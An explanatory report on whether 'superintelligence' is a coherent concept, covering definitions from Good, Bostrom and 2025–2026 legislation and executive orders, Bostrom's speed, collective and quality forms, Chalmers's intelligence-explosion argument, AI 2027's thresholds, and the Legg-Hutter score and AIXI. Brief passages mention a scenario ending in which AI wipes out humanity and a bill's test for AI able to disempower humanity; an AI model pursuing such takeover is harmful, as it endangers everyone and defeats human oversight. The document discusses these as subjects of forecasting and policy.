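# Is superintelligence a coherent concept?

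## What "superintelligence" has been taken to mean

Superintelligence, or artificial superintelligence (ASI), is hypothetical artificial intelligence that would greatly exceed human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Writers usually place it one step beyond artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly equal to a human across most cognitive tasks. Both terms describe capability, or how well a system performs tasks under stated conditions. Forecasters disagree about whether or when anyone will build ASI. Some critics reject the question because they think the word either refers to nothing definite or describes something that cannot exist.

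### From Good to Bostrom

Business Today credits the mathematician John von Neumann with first using the word "superintelligence", in the early 1950s, but cites no text. In "Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine" (1965), the British statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". He reasoned that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, that machine could design a better one still, and the result would be an "intelligence explosion".

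Good's definition is stricter than his argument requires. The machine must surpass every person at every intellectual activity, so it would not qualify if one gifted person could match it in a single field. But the intelligence explosion depends only on the machine's ability to design machines. A system that was far better than people at AI research and mediocre at poetry would not meet the definition, yet it could still start the explosion.

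Most writers now use the definition from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in which a superintelligence is an intellect of any kind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest" (quoted in Erler and Müller 2025, *The use and abuse of artificial intelligence (AI) for human enhancement*). Bostrom offered this definition tentatively. He left open whether such an intellect would be conscious and how it would work, and he went on to describe three forms it could take.

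Bostrom's definition is looser than Good's. It replaces "all" with "virtually all", which allows a few weak spots, and adds "of interest", which excludes trivial domains. It also replaces "any man however clever" with "humans", without specifying whether that means the average person, the best specialist or a large organisation, and it gives no threshold for "greatly".

Erler and Müller write that people typically explain superintelligence by starting from general human intelligence and adding "more of the same". That is a natural way to read Bostrom, but it adds an assumption to his definition. "More" suggests that intelligence is a quantity, and therefore a *scalar*, a single number by which one could rank every system and every human. Bostrom's definition instead requires a large lead in nearly all domains. Whether the two descriptions are equivalent is one of the main points in dispute.

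Bostrom also allowed for "domain-specific" superintelligence, which vastly outperforms people within one field and is useless outside it. Erler and Müller give as examples Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, and AlphaZero, Google's program for Go, chess and shogi. Nobody in the debate denies that such systems exist, and the dispute is about superintelligence that spans many fields.

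### A petition, two companies and a bill

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of AI, published a Statement on Superintelligence. It describes the goal of leading AI companies as systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". This is close to Bostrom's definition but stricter, because "all humans" restores Good's comparison with the most capable people. The signatories, among them the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, called for a ban until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". A draft Senate bill on data centres from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quotes this wording in its findings.

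Companies had meanwhile begun to use the word for things they meant to sell. In July 2025 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described "personal superintelligence" as AI that helps each user pursue their own goals, rather than centrally directed AI that automates most valuable work. By October 2026 he was using the phrase for a product line. "Muse is how we bring personal superintelligence to everyone," he said of Meta's current models, as quoted in Asianet Newsable's *Elon Musk Warns Of AI Shakeout*. In November 2025 Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, proposed a "humanist superintelligence", meaning very advanced AI that stays within set limits, serves people and is aimed mainly at particular problems such as medical diagnosis. In Bostrom's terms, Suleyman's proposal is closer to domain-specific superintelligence than to the general kind. Zuckerberg's phrase mostly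 describes whom the AI is for, and does not specify what level of performance would qualify.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar needed a definition with legal consequences because they wanted to outlaw superintelligence. They announced their plan on 3 September 2026 in a release from Sanders's office, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative tests. A system counts if it can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or if someone could easily modify it to do so. It also counts if it could plan and carry out "the disempowerment of humanity". The word "match" lowers the threshold considerably, because a system that only equals humans across a broad range of tasks is what most people call AGI. The disempowerment test doesn't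 require breadth, so a system with only a few dangerous skills might meet it.

### The renaming of 2026

The US government has used the term most loosely. On 22 September 2026, President Donald Trump told the United Nations General Assembly that American documents would replace "artificial" with "super", which he called "the much more accurate term" (Tom's Guide, *Trump wants to rebrand AI as ‘Super Intelligence’*). A week later he signed an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026), which directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" and "SI" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" and "AI" in correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents.

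The order's full text, in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, has two parts that do not fit together well. The opening section justifies the new name on the grounds that today's systems far exceed what the founders of the field envisioned and increasingly represent "a new era". Section 3 then defines "Super Intelligence" as whatever federal law already means by "artificial intelligence". That statutory definition, which Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* sets out, covers machine-based systems that make "predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments" for objectives that humans set. It contains no comparison with human performance, so a spam filter would seem to qualify.

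Trump gave his science adviser 60 days to propose a more specific statutory definition, reflecting the capabilities in the order's opening section. According to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026), the proposal was due by late November, the order does not require anyone to publish it, and only Congress can change the statute. No proposed definition had been made public by the start of December 2026. For now, "Super Intelligence" in a federal document means AI of any kind.

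On their companies' third-quarter earnings calls, Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, who heads Tesla and SpaceX, said "super intelligence", while the heads of Microsoft, Amazon and Alphabet kept to "AI", according to a CNBC report cited in Tom's Guide's *A few tech leaders are rebranding AI as ‘superintelligence’*. Trump's order binds only the executive branch, so the executives' choice of words is not simply a measure of who obeyed it. Zuckerberg's phrase was also more than a year old by then, as EconoTimes' *Meta Had Publicly Described Personal Superintelligence Before Trump’s Order* (2026) points out. Musk's switch looks more like a response to the White House. At one event there, he corrected himself from "AI" to "SI", according to a Bloomberg report in The Straits Times, *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The same report included Trump's claim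 that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates what listed companies tell investors, would soon make the term mandatory. Neither the White House nor the commission gave details.

The newer usage doesn't directly affect whether the older concept makes sense, but it can confuse readers. A 2026 document that warns of "super intelligence" may be about a chatbot, a machine beyond all human ability, or both. From here on, this report uses "superintelligence" and "ASI" as the opening paragraph did, to mean AI that greatly exceeds human performance across virtually all cognitive tasks. Exactly where that threshold lies is still disputed.

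### The two camps

The best-known account from people who expect ASI soon is *AI 2027*, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published in April 2025 with Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean. It defines superintelligence as a system much better than the best human at every cognitive task, which is stricter than Bostrom's definition. The scenario follows a fictional American company month by month as its AI systems become better than the best human programmers, then better than the best human AI researchers. Because those systems do the work of improving AI, each step arrives faster than the one before, as in Good's intelligence explosion, and superintelligence follows around the end of 2027. The scenario has two endings, one in which AI wipes out humanity and one in which a small group of people keeps control.

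Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, published "AI as Normal Technology" in the same month. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, so by "normal" they do not mean minor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as firms, professions and regulators absorb it, and they want governments to treat it as they have treated other powerful general-purpose technologies. They do not expect a sudden rise to superintelligence, and they hold that superintelligence itself is either incoherent or impossible, depending on how one defines it.

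### Four questions inside one word

"Incoherent" can cover four different complaints, and an argument that succeeds for one may leave the others untouched.

The most literal objection is that the term does not pick out anything. A definition fails in this way if it contradicts itself, as "the largest whole number" does, or if it leaves so much open that people could not sort even the clear cases. Vague edges alone are not a problem. "Tall" has no exact cut-off, but everyone agrees that a person of two metres ten is tall. Bostrom's "greatly" and "virtually all" are certainly vague, but a critic has to show that they are worse than vague. For instance, there might be no settled list of "all cognitive tasks", so that two reasonable people could disagree completely about the same machine without either making a mistake.

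A term can refer to something that nobody yet knows how to measure, as people could tell hot from cold long before anyone built a thermometer. If all cognitive ability reduced to one number, the question of whether a machine had far surpassed people would have a clear answer. If it does not, "more intelligent" loses its simplest meaning. That would not make the concept incoherent, because a machine ahead of people on every task would still outrank them. The hard cases are machines far ahead on some tasks and behind on others.

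Whether superintelligence is possible is a separate question from whether the concept is coherent. A perpetual motion machine is an intelligible idea, but physics rules it out. Superintelligence might also be impossible, if enough tasks leave no room for anyone to do much better than people already do. In noughts and crosses, two careful players always draw, so no machine can greatly outplay a careful child. In long multiplication, though, a basic calculator far outperforms everyone. How many important tasks resemble each of these is largely an empirical question, which a better definition won't answer.

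The last question is how much power such a system would have, meaning how able it would be to change the world to suit its aims. Power depends partly on capability and partly on access, resources and what others do in response. A superb strategist without money, allies or means of communication has little of it. Good and Bostrom both defined their terms by intellectual performance and treated effects on the world as a consequence to be argued for separately. Sanders and Casar made power part of the definition with their disempowerment test. Under the older definitions, a person can accept that superintelligence is well defined, measurable and possible, and still doubt that it would take over anything.

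Narayanan and Kapoor's charge, "incoherent or impossible", covers both whether the term refers to anything and whether such a thing is possible. They also make an argument about power. Much of the confusion in the wider debate comes from people answering one of these questions with evidence about another.

### Superintelligence as an "endpoint"

Erler and Müller report that some see superintelligence as the "ultimate endpoint" of AI research. That phrase also has more than one meaning. Mile running helps to distinguish them, since people have talked about endpoints there for a century.

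Bostrom's definition of superintelligence sets an endpoint in the sense of a threshold, like the four-minute mile. Roger Bannister broke four minutes in 1954, others soon followed, and runners kept getting faster. Similarly, a system that met Bostrom's definition might be only slightly better than one that did not.

"Superintelligence" can mean a theoretical maximum, a system that no possible system could outperform. The fastest mile a human body could ever run is a similar idea, and it is clear enough even though nobody knows the time and nobody may ever achieve it. Neither Good nor Bostrom required superintelligence to reach such a maximum, and a machine could far surpass every human while still falling well short of it.

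Superintelligence can also be a state that progress tends towards, like the mile time at which records level off, if they do. This is a claim about history, since records might stall well short of the body's limit because people lose interest or money runs out. *AI 2027* needs a claim of this sort as well as a threshold, because it holds that once AI can improve itself, its development will continue through human level and far beyond. Narayanan and Kapoor deny that it will.

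An objection to one of these three ideas may not apply to the others. If there is no such thing as a maximally intelligent machine, the idea of a threshold is unaffected, just as people could time Bannister's mile without knowing the fastest possible mile. And even if the threshold makes sense and some machine could in principle cross it, it remains to be shown that current research is heading there.

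## The case that superintelligence is a coherent idea

Defending the concept requires a clear case that people would recognise as superintelligence. The easiest way to find one is to start with a person, such as a competent chemist, and change one thing about her. She might think a thousand times faster, work alongside a million copies of herself, or follow reasoning that no living chemist can follow. None of these changes involves a contradiction, and each would plainly lead to better chemistry.

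### Bostrom's three forms

Bostrom sorted superintelligences along these lines in the third chapter of his book. EA Forum's *Speed superintelligence* uses his definition of a speed superintelligence, a system that can do what a typical human mind can do, but much faster. A person with enough time could reach the same conclusions. A mind that ran 10,000 times faster than ours would do about 27 years of thinking in a day, and a ten-second pause from a human colleague would feel longer than a day to it. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's notes on the chapter, suggests that such a mind might partly cope with its slow surroundings by being very small or living in a virtual world.

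A *collective superintelligence* consists of many smaller intellects, none of which needs to be remarkable. In a definition that the EA Forum attributes to Bostrom, their joint performance across many very general domains "vastly outstrips that of any current cognitive system". Companies and universities are a familiar, weak version of this, since they already do things that none of their members could do alone. Today's largest institutions do not qualify, because a collective superintelligence must vastly outperform any current system.

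*Quality superintelligence* is harder to define. EA Forum's *Quality superintelligence* describes a system at least as fast as a typical human mind but qualitatively much more intelligent. Bostrom explained the idea by analogy with chimpanzees. Slowness is not why a chimpanzee fails at algebra, and a thousand chimpanzees would do no better. If some possible mind stands to us roughly as we stand to chimpanzees, it could do intellectual work that we cannot do in practice, even if it were no quicker than we are at ordinary tasks.

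Bostrom's definition concerns what people can do in practice, so the objection that quality is only speed does not remove the distinction between them. The objection rests on the fact that a person with a pencil and enough paper can carry out any computer program step by step. If a quality superintelligence is a program, she could in principle reproduce all of its answers by hand. But she would be doing the job of the computer's hardware. She could copy out every line of a proof without understanding it, and she could not have written the program. A calculation of a million billion steps, which a modern AI chip finishes in about a second, would also take her some 30 million years at one step per second.

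Bostrom thought that the three forms of superintelligence differ in what they can do directly, which *Superintelligence 5* calls "direct reach", but not in what they can eventually bring about, which it calls "indirect reach". A fast enough mind could design a better one, and so could a large enough group.

The coherence of superintelligence is easiest to doubt in its quality form, because quality has no obvious unit. Speed can be measured by the hours a job takes, and size by the number of workers. According to the reading-group notes, it is unclear how one would multiply quality by a particular factor. But forecasts of a rapid takeoff rely mostly on quality, and have had to give it a number.

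### What digital minds have that brains lack

Bostrom also argued that machines are much better suited than brains to take these forms. Electronic components work about ten million times faster than neurons and exchange signals about two million times faster. The skull also limits how many neurons a brain can contain, while a computer can fill a warehouse.

Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) update the list in *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report they have since revised. They start from the fact that an AI is a program that can run on any computer powerful enough for it, then list six advantages that grow as computers improve. Two of these concern speed. An AI can take in and put out information very quickly, and today's language models can already read several books in seconds. Extra computing power can also speed up its internal reasoning, either by running each step faster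 or by pursuing more lines of thought at once.

Memory is another advantage. Current systems have already memorised large parts of the internet, and Genewein and colleagues see no sign that this is near the technical ceiling. An AI can also hold far more in working memory while it reasons than a person can. And because an AI does not depend on a particular machine, its operators can move it to a better computer, perhaps even while it runs, or spread it across several.

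Operators can copy a trained digital system exactly, including everything it has learned. People can't be copied, so training a second surgeon takes more than a decade, just as training the first did. Operators can also keep a backup of the system, start ten thousand copies when there is work to do and stop them afterwards without losing anything.

The copies can also learn from one another. Human experts pass on what they know by talking, writing and demonstrating, which loses much of it. Digital systems can store the full record of what one copy saw and did, and their developers can use it to train the others. If the copies are similar enough, they can also share the numerical adjustments that training makes to a network. Genewein and colleagues caution that a record of someone else's decisions can leave out the information needed to learn how to make such decisions, so a copy may learn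 less from a shared record than from its own experience.

All six advantages depend on how much computing power is available. Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year computation per dollar grows by a factor of about 1.5, spending on hardware by about 2.5 and the efficiency of algorithms by about three. Together, these multiply effective computing power by about 11 a year, which they round down to ten. If the trend lasted a decade, it would multiply effective computing power by ten billion, enough to run more copies of an AI than there are people on Earth for every copy running today. They stress that the estimate is uncertain, and that larger models or AI research itself might use up much of the growth.

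They also describe some disadvantages of digital machines. Brains may use less energy in principle, because analogue computation can be more efficient than digital. They cite the computer scientist Neil Lawrence, who argues that human beings think in deep abstractions partly because we communicate so slowly that we have to compress what we know before we can pass it on. A machine that can transmit everything may never need to compress what it knows, and so may never learn how.

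These advantages give limited support to the coherence of superintelligence. Each is a way a machine could far exceed people, and each can be stated without a theory of intelligence, in words per second or bytes of memory. But a very fast system with a huge memory might still have only human ideas. Alexander Lerchner, one of the report's authors, calls this possibility the "abstraction barrier". The authors imagine a modern AI model trained on as much text as today's models get, but only on the scientific knowledge of the time before Newton. They think it highly improbable that such a model could reason its way to general relativity, because it would lack concepts such as universal gravitation and calculus. If they are right, today's methods might produce superhuman speed and memory without superhuman quality. The thought experiment is only an intuition, since nobody has run it at that scale.

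### What copies can and cannot replace

Since copies are likely to be the cheapest thing to add, it matters whether enough of them could make up for a lack of speed or quality. The computer architect Gene Amdahl gave part of the answer in 1967, when he was writing about computers with many processors. Some parts of a job can be divided among many workers, and other parts have to happen in order. If s is the share that must happen in order and N is the number of workers, the job goes faster by a factor of

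1 / (s + (1 − s)/N).

Suppose that 10% of a job must be done in sequence and the rest can be split among any number of workers. Ten workers finish it 5.3 times faster than one worker, a hundred finish it 9.2 times faster and a thousand 9.9 times faster. Adding workers cuts the time for the other 90% to almost nothing but doesn't shorten the sequential 10%, so no number of workers can do the job more than ten times faster than one.

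A single worker who is 20 times faster finishes the whole job in a twentieth of the time, including the steps that must be done in order. So one fast worker can replace many slower ones, though the reverse is not always true. *Superintelligence 5* makes the same point and considers one exception, that a group may contain people with different knowledge and approaches. It answers that a single fast mind could try different approaches one after another.

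Amdahl's law also overstates how much groups can speed up work, because it leaves out the effort of coordinating them. Digital workers should need less of this effort than people, since they can exchange information faster. Genewein and colleagues suggest that an AI chief executive could in effect talk to every employee. But copies of one system bring less variety than a human team. Groups of people gain from dividing up the work and from having members who know different things. According to the report, it is an open question whether near-identical AI copies can gain in the second way. If all the copies share a blind spot, adding more of them won't correct it.

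The outside world limits how much speed can help. A biology project might take 100 days, 90 for planning and analysis and 10 for waiting while cells grow. Unlimited copies of a mind, or a single mind of unlimited speed, would cut the project to 10 days but no further, because neither makes cells grow faster. Higher-quality thinking could also shorten the wait, because a better biologist might see that a two-day experiment would answer the same question, or that existing data already answers it.

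Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) apply this kind of reasoning to AI research in *Takeoff Forecast*, a supplement to *AI 2027*. They estimate that an AI that matched the best human programmers and made writing code about 100 times faster would make improvements in AI software come only about five times faster, because researchers would still have to wait for experiments, discuss the results and decide what to try next. If the AI also matched the best human researchers, with at least 30 times their speed and numbers, the estimated speedup would rise to 25 times. If it were vastly better than the best researcher, with the same requirements for speed and numbers, the speedup would be 250 times. The tenfold difference between the last two figures is their estimate of what quality adds. These figures are not measurements, and they say that their forecast relies heavily on intuitive judgement.

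So quality matters most in the work where the forecasters expect the takeoff to happen. However, speed and numbers might be enough for superintelligence on their own. Genewein and colleagues imagine millions or billions of human-level systems, each running many times faster than a person. They think it would be hard to deny that this was a step beyond AGI, even though no single system was above human level. Whether the group would be superintelligent under Bostrom's definition depends on how much of intellectual work can be divided among many workers. The group would far outperform people at checking a country's tax returns, but it might make little difference to a problem that needs one new idea.

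### Chalmers's argument

The philosopher David Chalmers cared mainly about whether superintelligence will exist, but he also worked out how little one has to assume for the claim to make sense. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, turned Good's intelligence explosion into an explicit argument. He used three terms. "AI" means artificial intelligence at least as intelligent as an average human, "AI+" means AI more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, means AI far beyond that. As a rough guide to how far, he suggested that the gap between AI++ and the most intelligent human should be at least as large as the gap between that human and a mouse. The argument runs as follows:

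1. There will be AI, before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+, soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++, soon after.
4. So there will be AI++, before too long.

Chalmers uses "before long" to mean within centuries and "soon after" to mean within decades. He attaches the condition "absent defeaters" to each step. A defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their capacity to create other intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a decision not to build them.

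Chalmers gave two main reasons for the premise that there will be AI. The brain seems to be a physical machine, and if people could simulate that machine closely enough, the simulation would behave intelligently. Evolution also produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should be able to produce it too, and faster. He admitted that both arguments leave room for doubt, for example if the brain depends on processes that no machine can reproduce.

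Chalmers's argument from AI to AI+ assumes that the method that produces AI will be "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Ordinary reproduction creates human-level intelligence but is not extendible, because doing it better does not produce more intelligent babies. By contrast, people usually keep improving computer programs and learning algorithms after the first version works.

The step from AI+ to AI++ uses Good's argument, in which each machine designs a better one. It depends on Chalmers's *proportionality thesis*, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. If each generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than 100 times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the gains keep halving, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, intelligence levels off about 21% above where it began, far short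 of superintelligence.

Chalmers thought diminishing returns were perhaps the most serious structural obstacle to an intelligence explosion. He replied that small differences in design ability seem to produce large differences in results, citing Alan Turing, whose designs led to the computer, while an average person designed nothing important. But Turing was working on a new problem, when the easy discoveries were still available, so the example does not show that returns stay high. Chalmers himself called the case prima facie.

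Chalmers kept speed separate from intelligence, so a system does not count as more intelligent just because it is faster. The two can still reinforce each other. Suppose each generation takes two years of its own working time to build a successor that is 10% more intelligent and runs twice as fast. To an outside observer, the generations take two years, one year, six months and so on, and the total never exceeds four years. Physical limits would stop this process at some point, but he thought the systems might be far beyond human ability by then.

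### An explosion without "intelligence"

The argument so far assumes that intelligence is a single property and that we can compare how much of it different systems have. Chalmers acknowledged this assumption and removed it in a section called "The Intelligence Explosion Without Intelligence."

His argument used two capacities, which he called G and H, instead of overall intelligence. G amplifies itself, so systems with more of it are proportionately better at creating systems with still more of it. H is a capacity that people care about for its own sake. For instance, G might be programming skill and H some kind of scientific reasoning. If people can build a system with more G than they have, G will keep growing unless something prevents it. If H increases with G, H will grow too.

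Chalmers distinguished *strict* tracking, in which H rises at least in proportion to G, from *loose* tracking, in which H can reach any level if G is high enough. G has to amplify itself strictly, but H only has to track G loosely. It is also enough if G tracks the ability to *create* systems with H. In Chalmers's example, a brilliant designer need not be happy, but a better designer may well be better at designing happy systems. The correlations only have to hold within some type of system that people can build, not for every possible mind.

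Chalmers's argument does not fail just because intelligence is not one thing. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that warns of the dangers of superintelligence, has likewise replied to critics that intelligence need not be a single quantity. A critic has to argue either that no capacity amplifies itself for long or that the capacities we care about do not increase along with the ones that do. Chalmers called these "structural" and "correlation" obstacles, and he regarded both as open questions.

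But the new version proves less than the old one, because each H must be shown to increase with G. An explosion in programming skill might improve mathematical ability but not diplomacy. The resulting system would be superhuman in some fields, which falls short of Bostrom's definition. Superintelligence in the full sense requires that nearly every capacity of interest increase with G. Chalmers made a weaker claim, that he suspected there would be enough such correlations to make an explosion interesting.

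He also noticed a problem with measurement that his G and H do not remove. If the argument works on one scale, it will almost certainly fail on some other scale, such as a logarithmic one. Suppose that people have a G of 2 and that each generation doubles it, to 4, then 8, then 16. G grows in proportion to itself, as the argument requires, and passes 100 times our level within seven generations. If we instead score the same machines by the base-2 logarithm of G, we score 1 and our successors score 2, 3 and 4. Each generation then adds the same amount, which is a shrinking proportion of the score, and it takes 99 generations to reach 100 times our level.

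Chalmers responded by allowing only scales that agree reasonably well with our intuitive sense of "far more intelligent". This restriction is fair, but it makes the meaning of "far" depend on intuition. Loose tracking is easier to defend because it requires only that enough G brings any desired level of H, which stays true on any scale that keeps the systems in the same order and has no ceiling.

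### How far above the best human

*AI 2027* tries to put dates on superintelligence, which requires a more exact definition than intuition provides. It bases its definition on a familiar difference among people, the gap between an ordinary professional and the best one. A system is superintelligent if it surpasses the best professional by some multiple of that gap.

In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland define two stages of AI by multiples of the gap between the best and the median human. A "superintelligent AI researcher" is twice as far above the best researcher at an AI company as that researcher is above the company's median one. Artificial superintelligence is twice as far above the best human professional as that professional is above the median of the whole profession, "at every cognitive task". When Lifland described the scenario in episode *50* (2026) of AXRP, a podcast about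 AI safety research, he used the scenario's own looser wording, which gives no multiple.

AI Futures Project's newer forecast, *AI Futures Model* (2025), is slightly less demanding. It keeps the doubled gap but requires it only at "virtually all" cognitive tasks, which is Bostrom's phrase. It also adds an earlier milestone, a system at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. This is close to dominance, which means being at least as good on every task and better on some. Dominance can be checked by comparing ranks task by task, so the size of the gap has to be measured only for the step from this milestone to superintelligence.

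The size of a gap also depends on the scale. Suppose the median researcher scores 1 and the best scores 4. On a linear scale the gap is 3, so a system that exceeds the best by twice the gap scores 4 + 6 = 10. On a logarithmic scale the gap depends on the ratio between the scores, which is 4, so a system twice as far beyond the best scores 4 × 4 × 4 = 64. Two forecasters using different scales could agree about every fact and still disagree about whether a machine that scored 30 was superintelligent.

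Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the logarithmic reading for their superintelligent researcher, but they worded it in two ways that do not quite match. They say that the AI should be "2 doublings more" above the best researcher than the best is above the median, and also that the first gap should be twice the second in logarithmic terms. If the median researcher scores 1 and the best scores 4, both wordings give the AI a score of 64. If the best scores 8, the first wording gives 256 and the second gives 512.

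The AI Futures Project later replaced this with a more careful definition, in a footnote, that uses ranks. It ranks the AI among an unlimited number of hypothetical people drawn from whatever process produced today's researchers, for example from parallel Earths. It then converts the AI's percentile into the number of standard deviations above the median that it would represent on a bell curve. The AI's lead over the best human, in standard deviations, must be twice the best human's lead over the median. The choice of scale doesn't affect the result, because a person's rank is the same whether skill is scored linearly or logarithmically.

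This answers the 10-versus-64 problem. The method gives 10 if skill follows a bell curve, and 64 if skill is skewed so that its logarithm follows a bell curve, as incomes roughly are. The choice between 10 and 64, which looked arbitrary, therefore depends on how human ability is distributed, and that question has an answer, at least in principle.

In practice, this threshold can't be measured. If the best researcher is three standard deviations above the median, or about one person in 740, a superintelligent one has to be nine above it. That is about one person in nine billion billion, and only some 100 billion people have ever lived. No data could show how good such a person would be, so the forecasters have to extend a curve far beyond anyone who has existed. The method also gives a strange result if human ability has a hard ceiling. A machine slightly above that ceiling would outrank every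 possible person, so it would count as infinitely many standard deviations ahead. These problems make the threshold hard to locate, but they don't affect the clear cases. A system that outperformed the best specialists a thousandfold on every task would be superintelligent on any of these scales that went that high.

The AI Futures Project also had to say which tasks count. Under its working test for superintelligence, a system that arrived today, with the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, would have to be able to do 95% of the remote-work jobs in the United States at the required level. The "median professional" is the person who would be in the middle if everyone who sits the SAT, the American college entrance exam, had trained for the job. This keeps the standard from depending on how selective a profession is. The list of jobs leaves out much of what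 people do with their minds, including anything they have to do in person, but two people could use it to classify the same machine. The forecasters say their model's translation from skill at AI research, which it tracks in detail, to general ability is very rough.

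## The mathematical limit: universal intelligence and AIXI

The forecasters' definitions start with human professionals and extend upwards. Another approach starts with the best possible agent and makes no reference to people. In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined such an agent and named it AIXI. In 2007 he and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, published a formula that gives every possible agent a score for intelligence, with AIXI at the maximum. Their work is the most precise version of the claim that machine intelligence has a theoretical maximum.

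### The Legg-Hutter score

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) condensed definitions from psychologists and AI researchers into one. They defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then gave each part of that definition a mathematical form.

An agent and an environment take turns. The agent chooses an action, and the environment returns an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. The goal is part of the environment, since the rules for giving rewards determine what counts as success. In one example, a player guesses how many heads will come up on two coins and wins a dollar for a correct guess. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time. With biased coins, a good player would notice the pattern and might change the guess. An environment could also be chess, a maze, or anything else a computer program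 could in principle simulate.

The score of an agent π is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here Υ (upsilon) is the score and μ is an environment. Σ adds up the terms for every computable environment, of which there are infinitely many. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect in μ, and the definition includes only environments where this total cannot exceed 1. K(μ) is the *Kolmogorov complexity* of μ, the length in bits of the shortest program that simulates it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a short loop can print it, while a record of a trillion coin flips almost certainly has high complexity because no program much shorter than the record can reproduce it.

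The factor 2^(−K(μ)) is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of program halves it, so an environment that takes 20 bits counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 30. The weights have to be unequal, because equal positive weights on infinitely many environments would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose this weighting because of Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. They point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. For example, people asked to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 answer 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 fits the same four numbers and gives 58 next.

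### A world of three games

A simplified version with three environments shows how the arithmetic works. Each is a game with two buttons, left and right, and the player sees only the rewards. The first press can earn 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on. In Left, only left presses earn their reward, and in Right, only right presses do. In Switch, a press earns its reward if it differs from the previous press, so the first press earns nothing and the maximum total is 1/2. Suppose the shortest programs for the games are 2, 3 and 4 bits long, which makes the weights 1/4, 1/8 and 1/16. Real programs would be longer, so every score would be smaller.

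| Agent | Left (weight 1/4) | Right (weight 1/8) | Switch (weight 1/16) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always presses right | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.125 |
| Presses at random | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.203 |
| Alternates, starting with left | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 0.240 |
| Always presses left | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 |
| Best learner | 1 | 1/2 | 3/8 | 0.336 |

The best learner presses left first. If that earns a reward, the game must be Left, and it keeps pressing left. If not, the game is Right or Switch, and pressing right next earns a reward in both. The two games differ on the third press, and the learner presses right again because Right has the larger weight. If that press earns nothing, the game must be Switch, and the learner alternates from then on. No other strategy scores higher, but an agent that always presses right does better in Right, and one that alternates does better in Switch.

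Legg and Hutter rank more realistic agents by the same reasoning, without calculating scores. Deep Blue, the chess computer, ranks very low, because chess is one fairly complex environment among infinitely many and Deep Blue is useless in nearly all the others. A simple program that records which actions have been rewarded and mostly repeats them ranks higher. A program that also takes its previous moves into account ranks higher still, since it can learn games like Switch.

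### How AIXI chooses

AIXI extends the best learner's method from three games to all computable environments. It starts with a *prior*, the probabilities it gives to environments before it has any evidence. These are proportional to the weights in the score, so in the small world Left has probability 4/7, Right 2/7 and Switch 1/7. As evidence comes in, AIXI updates them by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities. After an unrewarded press of the left button, the probability of Left falls to zero, that of Right rises to 2/3 and that of Switch to 1/3. AIXI predicts using a mixture of all the environments not yet ruled out, each weighted by its current probability.

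This way of predicting is called Solomonoff induction, after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff. If some program generates a sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions Solomonoff induction makes is at most a fixed multiple of that program's length.

AIXI then considers every possible future, estimates how likely each is under the mixture, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward. Legg and Hutter use the example of a playground slide to show why looking only one step ahead is not enough. An agent at the bottom can rest, which gives a small reward, or climb, which gives none. If it climbs, it slides down on the next turn and receives 16 times the reward that resting would have given on that turn. An agent that considers only the next reward will rest forever, although climbing and sliding gives more than five times the total reward of resting twice.

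AIXI has no separate rule for exploring. Genewein and colleagues explain that planning already leads it to explore, because an action that would reduce its uncertainty has a high expected reward if the information would help it later. It doesn't seek novelty for its own sake, and it stops experimenting once it expects to lose more reward by experimenting than the answers would gain it.

### Best on average

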